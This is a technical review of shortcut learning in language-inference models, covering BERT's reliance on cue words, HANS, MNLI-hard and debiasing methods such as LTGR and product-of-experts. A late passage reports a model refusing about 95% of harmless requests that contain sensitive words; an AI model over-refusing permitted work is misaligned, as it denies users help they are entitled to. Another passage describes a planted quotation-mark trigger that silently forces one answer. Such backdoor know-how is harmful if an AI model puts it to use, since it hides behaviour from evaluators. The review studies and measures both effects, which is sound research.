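Du and colleagues list both Symmetric sets at 712 pairs, not 956. Removing the 239 originals would leave 717 pairs, so they presumably tested on the new pairs alone. This would upset the balance. For example, without the first row of the table above, the claim that Johnson did not play for the Lakers appears only as a supported claim, so a model that links "did not" with refuted claims would always get it wrong.

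A model that ignores the evidence but labels every original pair correctly would score 50% across all four pairs. On the three new pairs it would score 33%, because it would mislabel the original claim and get the new claim right in only one of its two pairs.

How much the result implies BERT relied on the claim depends on whether judging pairs by the claim alone yields 50% or 33% accuracy. If BERT judged some pairs this way and was 85.1% accurate on the others, an overall accuracy of 54.01% would mean it judged 89% of the pairs by the claim alone in the first case and 60% in the second. Both shares are large, though real models may not divide so neatly.

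FEVER has three labels and the Symmetric sets have two, so if the models could still answer "not enough information", each such answer counted as an error. World knowledge could also lower the scores. BERT learned from Wikipedia, and much of the new evidence is false, such as the statement that Johnson played only for the Giants. A model that answered from what it had learned from Wikipedia instead of from the evidence would fail without relying on any telltale word.

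The sentences are short and people agree on the labels, so general difficulty is unlikely to explain a loss of more than 20 points. The exact figure is only a rough guide, because the two versions differ by 8 points.

### Why hard examples are hard

The score of 75.38% on MNLI-hard is far above the zero that a model would get by following the hypothesis-only classifier, though it is often cited as a failure. The gap between scores on easy and hard examples has also narrowed as models have improved. The first two rows below come from Gururangan and colleagues. BERT's easy score is an estimate that assumes the same split of the data, with 53.9% of the pairs easy.

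| Model | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| BERT-base | 84.2% | about 92% | 75.4% |

Accuracy rose by about 6 points on easy pairs and 20 on hard ones from the first model to BERT. Most of the improvement therefore came from pairs where the hypothesis-only cues fail.

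A gap of about 16 points remains. The easy and hard sets probably differ in more than their cues, so even an unbiased model might not score equally on both. *HypoNLI* (2020), which builds its own easy and hard sets, states the usual assumption that it should score about equally. According to Gururangan and colleagues, removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves a set where the word mostly appears in neutral and entailed hypotheses. Treating "no" as a sign of contradiction then usually gives the wrong answer, so even a slight reliance on it lowers a model's score more than it would in balanced data.

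Doubtful labels should also be more common in the hard set. Williams and colleagues report that the majority label differed from the one the writer intended in 5.6% of the validated pairs. If someone wrote a typical contradiction and the majority called it neutral, a hypothesis-only classifier would tend to predict contradiction, and the pair would count as hard.

Nearly every model gets some of the same pairs wrong. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, and all 100 versions misclassified the same 526 of the 9,815 development pairs. Some of these pairs are arguably mislabeled, and others require counting or world knowledge, such as how long a forearm is. *MERGE* (2025) found 30 pairs in SNLI and MNLI that all of its models misclassified, and annotators had disagreed strongly about 66% of them.

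One attempt to separate the effect of the shortcut from the difficulty of the examples suggests that the shortcut accounts for less than half of BERT's drop on the hard set. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) compares ordinary BERT-base with an upper bound, presumably the score of a method that knows the hypothesis-only bias in advance. BERT scored only 4% lower on the hard set, and the paper calls it reasonably robust to this bias. The upper bound may be too low, since no method removes a bias perfectly.

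Srikanth and Rudinger reached a similar view by rewriting premises. One of their controls, a word-counting model given both texts, shows how poorly a model performs when it really depends on words. It labelled only 16% of the rewritten SNLI pairs correctly, while RoBERTa labelled most of them correctly.

### What HANS can show about words

A score near 50% on HANS is good evidence that a model ignores word order, but poor evidence that it prefers words at the top of a ranking. "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" contain the same words, so a model that ignored their order would fail on this pair even if it weighed every word perfectly.

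Du and colleagues acknowledge that HANS mainly tests for overlap, but observe that models with less lexical bias also do better on it. Results from Ravuru and Srivastava offer some independent support. When they retrained BERT to discount single-word cues, its HANS score rose from 52.4% to 60.5%, though they used only one random seed for the retrained model. A connection is plausible because a model that treats "the" as a sign of entailment will lean toward entailment on HANS, where nearly every sentence contains "the". The score alone does not distinguish that habit from a rule about overlap.

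General difficulty explains little of the result. HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS and, in another study, 92% on MNLI. But the workers tested on HANS did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), and three linguists averaged 97%. BERT's errors are almost all on non-entailed pairs. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), BERT-base averaged over 99% on every kind of entailed pair. It averaged 10% when the hypothesis was a continuous stretch of the premise but did not follow from it, as with the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" and the hypothesis "The lawyer danced".

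### The classification head and the luck of the run

Other researchers obtained better HANS scores from BERT-base with a simple output layer and almost the same accuracy on MNLI. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) reports 62.40%, and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports 61.88%. Du and colleagues suggest that the LSTM-based classifier they added to study shortcuts made shortcut learning worse.

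The explanation is possible, but chance could produce most of the difference. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT from the same pre-trained weights, varying only the initial weights of the simple output layer and the order of the training examples. Scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on MNLI, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs where the subject and object change places.

The variation was concentrated in one of the six HANS categories, the non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Because the categories are equal in size, that range alone can move the overall score by 50/6, or 8.3 points. Du's models differed from the others by about 10 points. Ravuru and Srivastava measured 52.4% before retraining, which is almost exactly Du's figure.

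The difference in training length should instead have given Du and colleagues' models an advantage on HANS. They trained for six passes, twice as many as in the 100 runs. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that BERT's reliance on overlap gradually declined during training and was lower in larger models. Comparing the two output layers over many runs would settle the question, because three runs are too few for a test on which identical models differ this much.

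### A planted quotation mark

The most direct evidence on single words comes from a shortcut that Du and colleagues planted. They randomly chose 10% of the entailment examples in MNLI's training set and started each hypothesis with a type of double quotation mark that rarely occurs in the original data. They then trained DistilBERT and tested it on MNLI-hard with the mark added to every hypothesis.

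When the mark was present, the model with the planted shortcut labelled every pair as entailment, so it scored 100% on the entailed pairs and 0% on the others. An ordinary DistilBERT scores 72.95% on MNLI-hard without the mark. On normal data, the model with the shortcut scored 81.96%, only 0.4 points below the ordinary one, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

Du and colleagues see this as further confirmation that models rely on words with high local mutual information (LMI). They don't report the mark's LMI, but it is easy to estimate. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, about a third of them entailments, so the mark occurs about 13,090 times. Premises average 22.3 words. If hypotheses average about 11, the training set has roughly 13.1 million word occurrences. Nearly every occurrence of the mark is in an entailment, so

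LMI ≈ (13,090 / 13,100,000) · log(1 / (1/3)) ≈ 0.0010 × 1.10 ≈ 0.0011

This almost certainly puts the mark near the top of the ranking for entailment. For comparison, Gururangan and colleagues list the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI, and the most common of the five appears in 7.6% of contradiction hypotheses. Even if that word occurred once in each of those hypotheses and nowhere else, its LMI would be only about 0.0008.

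The high LMI does not explain the result, however, because a word only weakly associated with entailment could have the same score. A word with 40% of its occurrences in entailments and 30% under each of the other labels would reach an LMI of 0.0011 if it occurred about 197,000 times. A classifier that used this word correctly would raise the odds of entailment against either other label by only a third, which would not justify answering "entailment" every time.

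The near-perfect correlation is therefore the better explanation for the model's complete reliance on the mark. Natural cues, such as "did not" in FEVER, are less strongly correlated with a label. Frequency may still matter for whether the model learns the cue at all, but Du and colleagues tried only one setting, in which the mark was both common and almost perfectly predictive. Adding the mark to only 131 entailment examples would keep the correlation and divide the LMI by 100. If the model still followed the mark every time, frequency would hardly matter.

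The experiment shows that a sufficiently reliable cue can override everything else in the input. By design, the mark never appeared in a contradiction or neutral pair, so nothing in the training data indicated that it was irrelevant. They also conclude that models rely exclusively on simple features with high LMI and ignore all complex ones, which goes too far, since the same model was right on 82% of ordinary pairs, where the mark could not help it.

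### Large language models on shortcut tests

BERT learned its shortcuts from a labelled training set. A large language model can do natural language inference (NLI) from a written instruction, so there may be no labelled training set in which to count words. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight models on MNLI and on several altered or specially built sets. Some prompts contained only an instruction, and others added three solved MNLI examples (in-context learning). The table gives the models' accuracy on ordinary pairs, on two kinds of HANS pairs, and on MNLI pairs with a true but irrelevant negation, such as "and green is not red", added to the end of the hypothesis.

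| Model and examples in the prompt | MNLI | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Continuous stretch, not entailed | Added negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, none | 85.6% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4, three | 83.9% | 96.7% | 99.3% | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, none | 56.7% | 69.5% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three | 61.7% | 93.3% | 38.7% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
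| Llama 2 70B, none | 57.7% | 66.9% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, three | 57.8% | 100.0% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 45.2% |

GPT-4 had essentially solved the overlap pairs that BERT got wrong, including those that swap subject and object, but it still had trouble when the hypothesis was a continuous stretch of the premise.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, with or without examples in the prompt, but the overlap results for Llama 2 70B support a narrower claim. Its average accuracy over entailed and non-entailed pairs was 53.8% without examples and 51.8% with them, so it could barely tell the two apart. The examples mainly changed its default answer to "entailment". GPT-3.5 Turbo did get worse with examples, falling from an average of 76.7% to 66.0%. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the results for BERT models of different sizes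 both contradict a general rule that newer or larger models do worse.

These experiments also don't test whether a model picks up a planted cue from its prompt, because the three examples were random. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work by Tang and colleagues that tested this in GPT-2 and OPT with simple cues such as letters and signs.

The result for added negation comes closest to the lexical shortcuts in MNLI. GPT-4 lost 31 points, although the added words did not change the correct label. But strange additions may confuse a model even without a negation. GPT-4 lost 18 points when Yuan and colleagues instead added phrases like "red is red" five times. The number of wrong answers that were "contradiction" would be more informative than the accuracy.

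More recent results on overlap are sparse and concern small models or new datasets. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 52.3% on HANS with examples in the prompt. Strengthening several attention heads that process sentence structure raised this to 54.9%. The leading models of 2026 are far larger and much stronger than GPT-4, so the Gemma result doesn't indicate how they would perform. A high HANS score from one of them would also be hard to interpret, because the test has been public since 2019 and its templates may be in the training data.

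Datasets still contain the word-overlap cue. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests how well overlap alone predicts the label. The rule guesses entailment for high overlap, contradiction for medium and neutral for low. It was right for 57.0% of the unfiltered pairs, 54.1% after filtering, and 39.7% in the hard part of the dataset. These figures don't show whether any model uses the rule.

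None of this evidence concerns word frequency. Even the added negations test a familiar kind of word without varying how common it is.

### Sentence patterns tied to a topic

Language models can also learn to associate the form of a sentence with its subject matter. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They count a template as spuriously predictive of a topic if it is much more frequent in text on that topic than in the data as a whole. This measures association in the same way as pointwise mutual information, so common templates get no extra weight.

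They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on about 21,600 statements that link two things, such as a place and its country. Each type of link had its own template. They then tested whether the model could complete a statement when they changed the words or borrowed a template from another topic. The scores for the largest model, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

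| Wording of the template | Usual topic | Borrowed from another topic |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The model had learned to use the templates. Reversing the meaning with antonyms did not change its score as long as the template fitted the topic, but a template from another topic cut the score by more than half.

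It is less clear whether this counts as a shortcut. Shaib and colleagues worded every statement neutrally to avoid giving away the topic, using phrases such as "X has a fundamental association with Y". But a person can be associated with a birthplace, an occupation or a religion. The template may therefore have been the only sign of which answer was expected, in which case a model had to use it to fit the training data.

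Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. On a sentiment task, with synonyms in the template, OLMo-2 7B fell from 0.85 to 0.48 and GPT-4o from 0.69 to 0.36. However, they counted a template as belonging to the topic if the model answered correctly with it, and as foreign if the model answered incorrectly. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close synonym, so some drop would appear even without any link between syntax and topic. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether the model trained on the relevant data. These problems make the controlled experiment the stronger part of the study.

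### Agents that search on cue

In *Spurious Tool Use* (September 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found a shortcut that affects what a model does before it answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it received a reward only for a correct final answer. Every factual question included an irrelevant cue, such as a made-up web index label.

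The trained agent then received mathematics problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the index label raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent could search and then ignore what it found. A test that checked only final answers would therefore have missed nearly all of the extra searches.

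Yang and colleagues also varied the correlation, using another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags. Du and colleagues had not varied the correlation for the quotation mark. The table shows how many percentage points the tag instruction added to the search rate on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Share of examples with the cue that were factual questions | DeepMath | GSM8K |
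|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect disappeared somewhere between 80% and 70%, which supports the view that a cue's reliability matters, at least for this cue. Yang and colleagues trained each version only once and leave open whether the threshold applies to other cues or larger experiments.

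A reliable cue was not sufficient for the agent to learn a shortcut either. When the researchers attached code-related cues to the mathematics problems, the agent did not learn to run unnecessary code on factual questions. They link this to how well the agent had learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

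To separate this from the meaning of the cue, they also attached the code-related cues to the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer. These are the increases in the search rate on mathematics problems, again in percentage points.

| Cue on every factual question | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| Instruction to use answer tags | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| Reference tag | 7.7 | 20.1 |
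| Header of a code notebook | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| First line of a Python script | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Code tag | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Each cue appeared with all 500 factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. If we count each cue as a single word, all six have the same frequency, correlation with the task and LMI, but their effects range from zero to 39 points. The agent already had associations with things like web index labels and lines of code before it trained on the task, and counting the training examples would not have predicted which cues it would follow.

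## Using the shortcut degree to retrain a model

Du and colleagues used the shortcut degree, b, to train a second model that should rely less on shortcuts. Their method, LTGR (Long-Tailed distribution Guided Regularizer), makes the model less sure of its answers on the examples that b identifies as solved by shortcut. If b identifies these examples correctly, the training should help the model where the shortcuts fail, so the method also tests b.

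### Softening the teacher's probabilities

LTGR has four steps:

1. Train a model in the usual way. This model is the teacher.
2. Calculate b for every training example. It is high if one of the two highest-scoring words is in the head of the ranking and the scores stayed stable during training.
3. Soften the teacher's probabilities for each example according to b.
4. Train a student with the same architecture on a mixture of the true labels and the softened probabilities, then discard the teacher.

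If σⱼ is the teacher's probability for label j, the softened probability is

sⱼ = σⱼ^(1 − b) / Σₖ σₖ^(1 − b)

Suppose the teacher's probabilities are (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). With b = 0 they stay the same. With b = 0.5 the formula takes their square roots, 0.949, 0.265 and 0.173, and divides each by the total, which gives about (0.68, 0.19, 0.12). With b = 1 it raises each probability to the power 0, which gives 1, so each label gets one third.

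The student's loss gives a weight of 0.2 to the true label and 0.8 to the softened probabilities:

loss = 0.2 · H(y, p) + 0.8 · H(s, p)

Here p is the student's output, y puts all the probability on the true label, and H(t, p) = −Σⱼ tⱼ log pⱼ is the cross-entropy. Training with this loss is the same as training on the single target 0.2y + 0.8s. If the first label in the example is correct, its target probability is 0.92 with b = 0, 0.75 with b = 0.5 and 0.47 with b = 1. The softening shrinks the top label's lead but never puts another label ahead of it.

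A moderate b barely changes the probabilities of a very confident teacher. If they are (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), softening lowers the first to 0.96 when b = 0.45 and to 0.41 when b = 0.95. Two examples with equally stable scores could easily have these values of b if only one of them has a head word among its top two words. LTGR may therefore come close to sorting the data into two groups, one whose probabilities become nearly uniform and one whose probabilities stay nearly the same.

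The formula comes from *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), which calls the method confidence regularization. In place of b, it uses the probability that a deliberately limited "biased" model assigns to the correct label. For HANS, this model was given only measures of how similar the words of the two texts are, so Utama and colleagues had to know in advance which shortcut to correct. Du and colleagues present LTGR as free of this requirement, but ranking single words means assuming that the shortcut is a word.

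### Reweighting and product-of-experts

Du and colleagues compared LTGR with two methods that also use a biased model. Reweighting, one of the two, multiplies each example's loss by 1 minus the probability the biased model gives the correct label. If that probability is 90%, the example's loss is reduced to a tenth.

Product-of-experts multiplies the main model's probability for each label by the biased model's, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Training computes the loss on these combined probabilities but updates only the main model, which is used alone at test time.

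*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* derives a gradient that shows why this discourages shortcuts. The gradient on the main model's score for the correct label has magnitude 1 − c, where c is the combined probability of that label. Suppose the main model gives each of three labels a probability of one third. If it were trained alone, the magnitude would be 0.67. If the biased model gives the correct label 0.9, c is also 0.9 and the magnitude is only 0.1. If the biased model gives it 0.05, the magnitude is 0.95. So the main model learns little from examples that the shortcut solves, and more than it would alone from examples where the shortcut misleads.

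Both methods, however, discard much of what a model could learn from the easy examples. Confidence regularization keeps these examples at full weight and lowers only the certainty of their labels. When Utama and colleagues corrected BERT for word overlap, confidence regularization and product-of-experts raised its HANS score from 61.1% to 69.1% and 69.2%, respectively. Product-of-experts lowered BERT's score on the MNLI test set by 1.6 points, while confidence regularization did not lower it.

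### Results for LTGR

Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with BERT-base. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 | 85.10 | 54.01 | 62.40 |
| Reweighting | 83.54 | 76.83 | 57.30 | 84.32 | 56.37 | 64.89 |
| Product-of-experts | 82.19 | 77.08 | 58.57 | 82.35 | 58.09 | 64.27 |
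| LTGR | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 | 85.46 | 57.88 | 65.03 |

LTGR and product-of-experts scored within 0.8 points of each other on each of the four shortcut tests. But on ordinary data, product-of-experts lost 2.0 points on MNLI and 2.8 on FEVER, while LTGR lost none.

These are averages of three runs, and Du and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. Utama and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.6 points on HANS over five runs, so the order of the three corrections on that dataset means little. The Symmetric sets are small, and the gain of 3.87 points on version 1 is about 28 of its 712 pairs.

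LTGR's HANS score is also lower than the 61.1% that Utama and colleagues measured for uncorrected BERT with a simple output layer. So if the LSTM-based classifier did make shortcut learning worse, part of LTGR's gain may only have offset that effect. The gains were smaller with DistilBERT, at 0.7 points on MNLI-hard and 2.1 on HANS.

Increasing the weight on the softened probabilities improved accuracy on MNLI-hard up to a point, but 0.9 was too high. At that weight, the target for the correct label is only 0.40 when b = 1, barely above one third.

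### The planted mark after retraining

LTGR only partly corrected DistilBERT's reliance on the planted quotation mark. When every hypothesis in MNLI-hard began with the mark, LTGR raised accuracy from 0% to 30.45% on contradictions and from 0% to 17.53% on neutral pairs. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell slightly, from 100% to 98.63%. The average over the three labels after LTGR was about 49%, compared with 72.95% for an ordinary DistilBERT on the same pairs without the mark.

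The formula may explain why the correction was so weak. Even with b = 1, the target for a marked training example is about 0.47 for entailment and 0.27 for each other label. A student that used only the mark could match this target by giving entailment odds of 1.75 to 1 over each other label. Ordinary training sets no such limit. With the softened target, other words can outweigh the mark, but every marked training example is still labelled entailment.

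Product-of-experts might do better here. A biased model that had learned the mark would predict entailment with near certainty, so training would do very little to make the main model associate the mark with entailment. Du and colleagues report this experiment only for LTGR.

### What remains when the scores are shuffled

To test whether b matters, Du and colleagues reassigned its values to random training examples and trained another student. They also trained students with only one component of b, either u, which records whether a top word is in the head, or v, which measures how stable the scores were.

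| Score used for softening | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| b, shuffled | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |
| v only | 84.35 | 76.51 | 56.39 |
| u only | 84.28 | 76.56 | 57.12 |
| b | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |

Shuffled scores still improved performance on HANS by 3.1 points, compared with 5.9 for the unshuffled scores. About half of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on identifying which examples involve shortcuts.

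Learning from a teacher's probabilities seems to help by itself. Utama and colleagues trained a student on unsoftened probabilities, with no bias score, and its HANS score rose from 61.1% to 64.4%, about two fifths of the gain from their full method.

MNLI-hard provides better evidence for b than HANS does. On MNLI-hard, the student scored 1.7 points above ordinary training with the correct scores and 1.7 points below it with shuffled scores, a difference of 3.5 points. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, the standard deviation over six runs of BERT was only 0.4 points on MNLI-hard, but 6 points on the non-entailed half of HANS. Chance could easily explain the 2.8-point difference between b and shuffled b on HANS, but it probably doesn't explain the difference on MNLI-hard.

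So b contains useful information, but that information may not be about head words. Softening by v alone worked almost as well as softening by u alone, and v doesn't use the word ranking. v is high for examples whose predictions and scores settled early, so the sharpest targets go to examples that the model learned late. Many measures of how easy an example is might have the same effect.

The result for u could also have other explanations, because u may depend on a text's label or on how many common words the text contains. Shuffling b across the whole dataset removes all of these relationships at once. A more specific control would calculate u from randomly chosen words in each text instead of the words with the highest integrated gradients (IG) scores. If retraining with that version worked equally well, the IG scores would be unnecessary.

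### Using the mistakes of a weak model

Another way to find shortcut examples is to train a model that is too limited to learn much besides shortcuts. *Learning from others' mistakes* uses TinyBERT, with 4 million parameters, as the biased model in product-of-experts, without specifying which features it should use.

To see what TinyBERT had learned, the researchers examined 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 46% it wrongly predicted contradiction, and nearly all of those hypotheses contained a negation. In 51% it wrongly predicted entailment, mostly for pairs sharing at least five words. The errors suggested that it relied on both negation and word overlap, but ranking single words can only identify negation.

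| Model | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.93 | 46.65 | 99.80 | 0.44 |
| BERT-base, ordinary | 84.52 | 76.96 | 98.12 | 26.74 |
| BERT-base, product-of-experts | 81.35 | 76.54 | 81.13 | 56.41 |
| BERT-base, product-of-experts plus ordinary loss | 83.32 | 77.63 | 94.51 | 41.35 |

Product-of-experts raised the average over the two halves of HANS from 62.4% to 68.8%, but it lowered the score on MNLI by 3.2 points and did not help on MNLI-hard. Adding the ordinary loss kept most of the gain on HANS and reduced the drop on MNLI to 1.2 points. On FEVER, product-of-experts raised accuracy on the Symmetric set from 55.1% to 60.0% and lowered it on the development set from 85.6% to 82.0%.

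The weak model must also not be too capable. With a weak model of 41 million parameters, BERT labelled 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs correctly but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%. BERT had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer the weak model would give, so a high score on the non-entailed pairs alone can be a sign of failure.

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) made a biased model by limiting the data instead of the model. They trained BERT for three passes over 2,000 MNLI examples. They based this on an experiment in which they added a number standing for a label to 30% of the training pairs. The number matched the true label in 60% to 90% of those pairs, depending on the version. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs with the right number and almost 0% on pairs with the wrong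 one. This is more direct evidence that models learn easy cues first than any result based on b, because it requires neither attributions nor a split of the data.

The table compares their results with those of biased models designed to detect overlap.

| Method | HANS, overlap known | HANS, bias unknown | MNLI, bias unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 81.4 |
| Product-of-experts | 67.9 | 68.5 | 80.7 |
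| Confidence regularization | 69.1 | 67.7 | 83.9 |

Ordinary BERT scored 61.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI. Not knowing the shortcut made little difference on HANS, and confidence regularization again lost the least on ordinary data.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) introduces InterpoLL, which uses a weak model, TinyBERT, without changing the loss function. When TinyBERT gets an example right, InterpoLL blends the main model's vector for that example with its vector for another example with the same label that TinyBERT got wrong. The second example contributes up to half of the blend. BERT-base trained this way scored 75.6% on HANS, compared with 62.4% after ordinary training, and its MNLI score fell by only 0.3 points. On FEVER, its out-of-distribution score rose from 55.9% to 68.7%, while its development-set score fell by 0.6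 points.

Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a probe could recover shortcut features from the models' vectors. Overlap was easier to recover after confidence regularization (a score of 4.5) than after ordinary training (2.9) or InterpoLL (2.7). The older methods may therefore stop a model from using a feature that its vectors still represent. That isn't necessarily a fault, particularly for negation, which a good model has to represent.

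Another of their results is hard to believe. When they gave 5% of the training examples a wrong label, ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.9% to 41.8%. MNLI already contains a similar share of doubtful labels, so another 5% should not cut accuracy in half. This is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the gains.

### Different results for the same methods

Alavi (2026, *Peel, Don't Whack*) repeated the comparison with BERT-base and three random seeds, and the gains from product-of-experts with a weak model nearly disappeared.

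| Method | MNLI | HANS | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| Product-of-experts, overlap known | 83.3 | 69.8 | 58.5 |
| Product-of-experts, weak model | 82.5 | 59.8 | 29.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 79.7 | 58.3 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten training pairs | 84.5 | 64.7 | 31.7 |

With the weak model, BERT gained 9 points on the non-entailed pairs but lost nearly 8 on the entailed ones. Only the version with prior knowledge of overlap improved the score on HANS by around 10 points.

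Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong. Korakakis and colleagues report 71.8% on HANS for this method, but Alavi measured 58.3% and Ravuru and Srivastava measured 58.2%. Tuning may explain part of the gap, since Alavi used one fixed weight. Still, a difference of more than 13 points for the same method, model and test is larger than most improvements in this literature.

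Ravuru and Srivastava's gain of up to 12.58 points on HANS is also harder to interpret because results varied between runs. In their experiments, plain product-of-experts reached 63.8% and the best version using their confirmed patterns reached 65.0%, with standard deviations of more than 4 points. So most of the gain came from product-of-experts itself.

A better pre-trained model can matter more than any of these corrections. In Alavi's tests, DeBERTa-v3-base, a later encoder, scored 77.3% on HANS and 90.2% on MNLI with ordinary training. It scored higher on HANS than every corrected BERT-base model above, including InterpoLL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model given only instructions, scored 82.2% on HANS but just 73.8% on MNLI.

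### Correcting for particular words

Du's later work with Li and colleagues kept IG but replaced the softened labels. Their method, DBR, masks the words with the highest IG scores and penalises the model if its output changes. The penalty is risky for words like "not", because masking them should often change the answer.

Alavi had the same difficulty with rewritten training data. For the last row of the table above, a language model rewrote MNLI pairs according to 12 instructions, such as adding a negation or reducing overlap, while trying to preserve the label. A second model then checked the label. This raised the HANS score by 5.7 points with almost no loss on MNLI.

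Alavi also tested whether a program could discover the shortcuts by comparing the examples that BERT found easy and hard. In one run, 46% of the easy contradictions had "no" in the hypothesis, compared with 4% of the hard ones. But the language model that summarised such differences mostly described them as matters of style. A simpler version based on word counts flagged "no" in all three runs, but the proposed correction failed a quality check because another model rejected 8% to 12% of the edits to negations. Neither version identified overlap as a shortcut, because neither represented the relation between the two texts.

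Correcting one shortcut can expose another. Alavi proves this for a linear model in which every cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the correct label. Suppose the meaning contributes 1, a negation contributes 1.5 and misleading overlap subtracts 2. The total is 0.5, so the model is right. If training removes the effect of the negation, the total is −1 and the model is wrong. In this model, accuracy on the worst combination of cues never falls, but accuracy on other combinations can. Something similar happened with BERT, whose HANS score fell from 59.0% to 56.6% after a correction for wordy hypotheses and rose to 62.3% after further corrections. A method like LTGR, which looks only for words, could similarly reduce accuracy on pairs with misleading overlap.

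### Corrections for language models

Lexical shortcuts also affect which requests language models refuse. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tests a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on 150 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that contain the same sensitive words. After standard reinforcement learning for safety, the model refused 98.67% of the harmful requests and 94.67% of the harmless ones. After training to separate the words from the intent, it refused 98.00% of the harmful requests and 32.67% of the harmless ones. But the researchers generated the harmless requests with the same procedure as their method, so the model could do worse on other harmless requests.

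In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) correct for shortcuts without retraining. They use a second model to create versions of an input in which the suspected shortcut has a different value, then take a weighted average of the language model's predictions. Their best method performs nearly as well as a model fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Someone still has to name the shortcut first, and the right weights depend on the training data, which users often cannot see.

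Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the weights instead. They break down the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights into directions ordered by size, and keep only the largest. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, this reduced the accuracy gap associated with the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had removed a malicious persona by blocking the largest direction, so which directions to remove seems to depend on the shortcut. A cue in online comments might have a smaller effect on the weights because it appears in only some comments, whereas the persona was present in every example of the insecure-code data.
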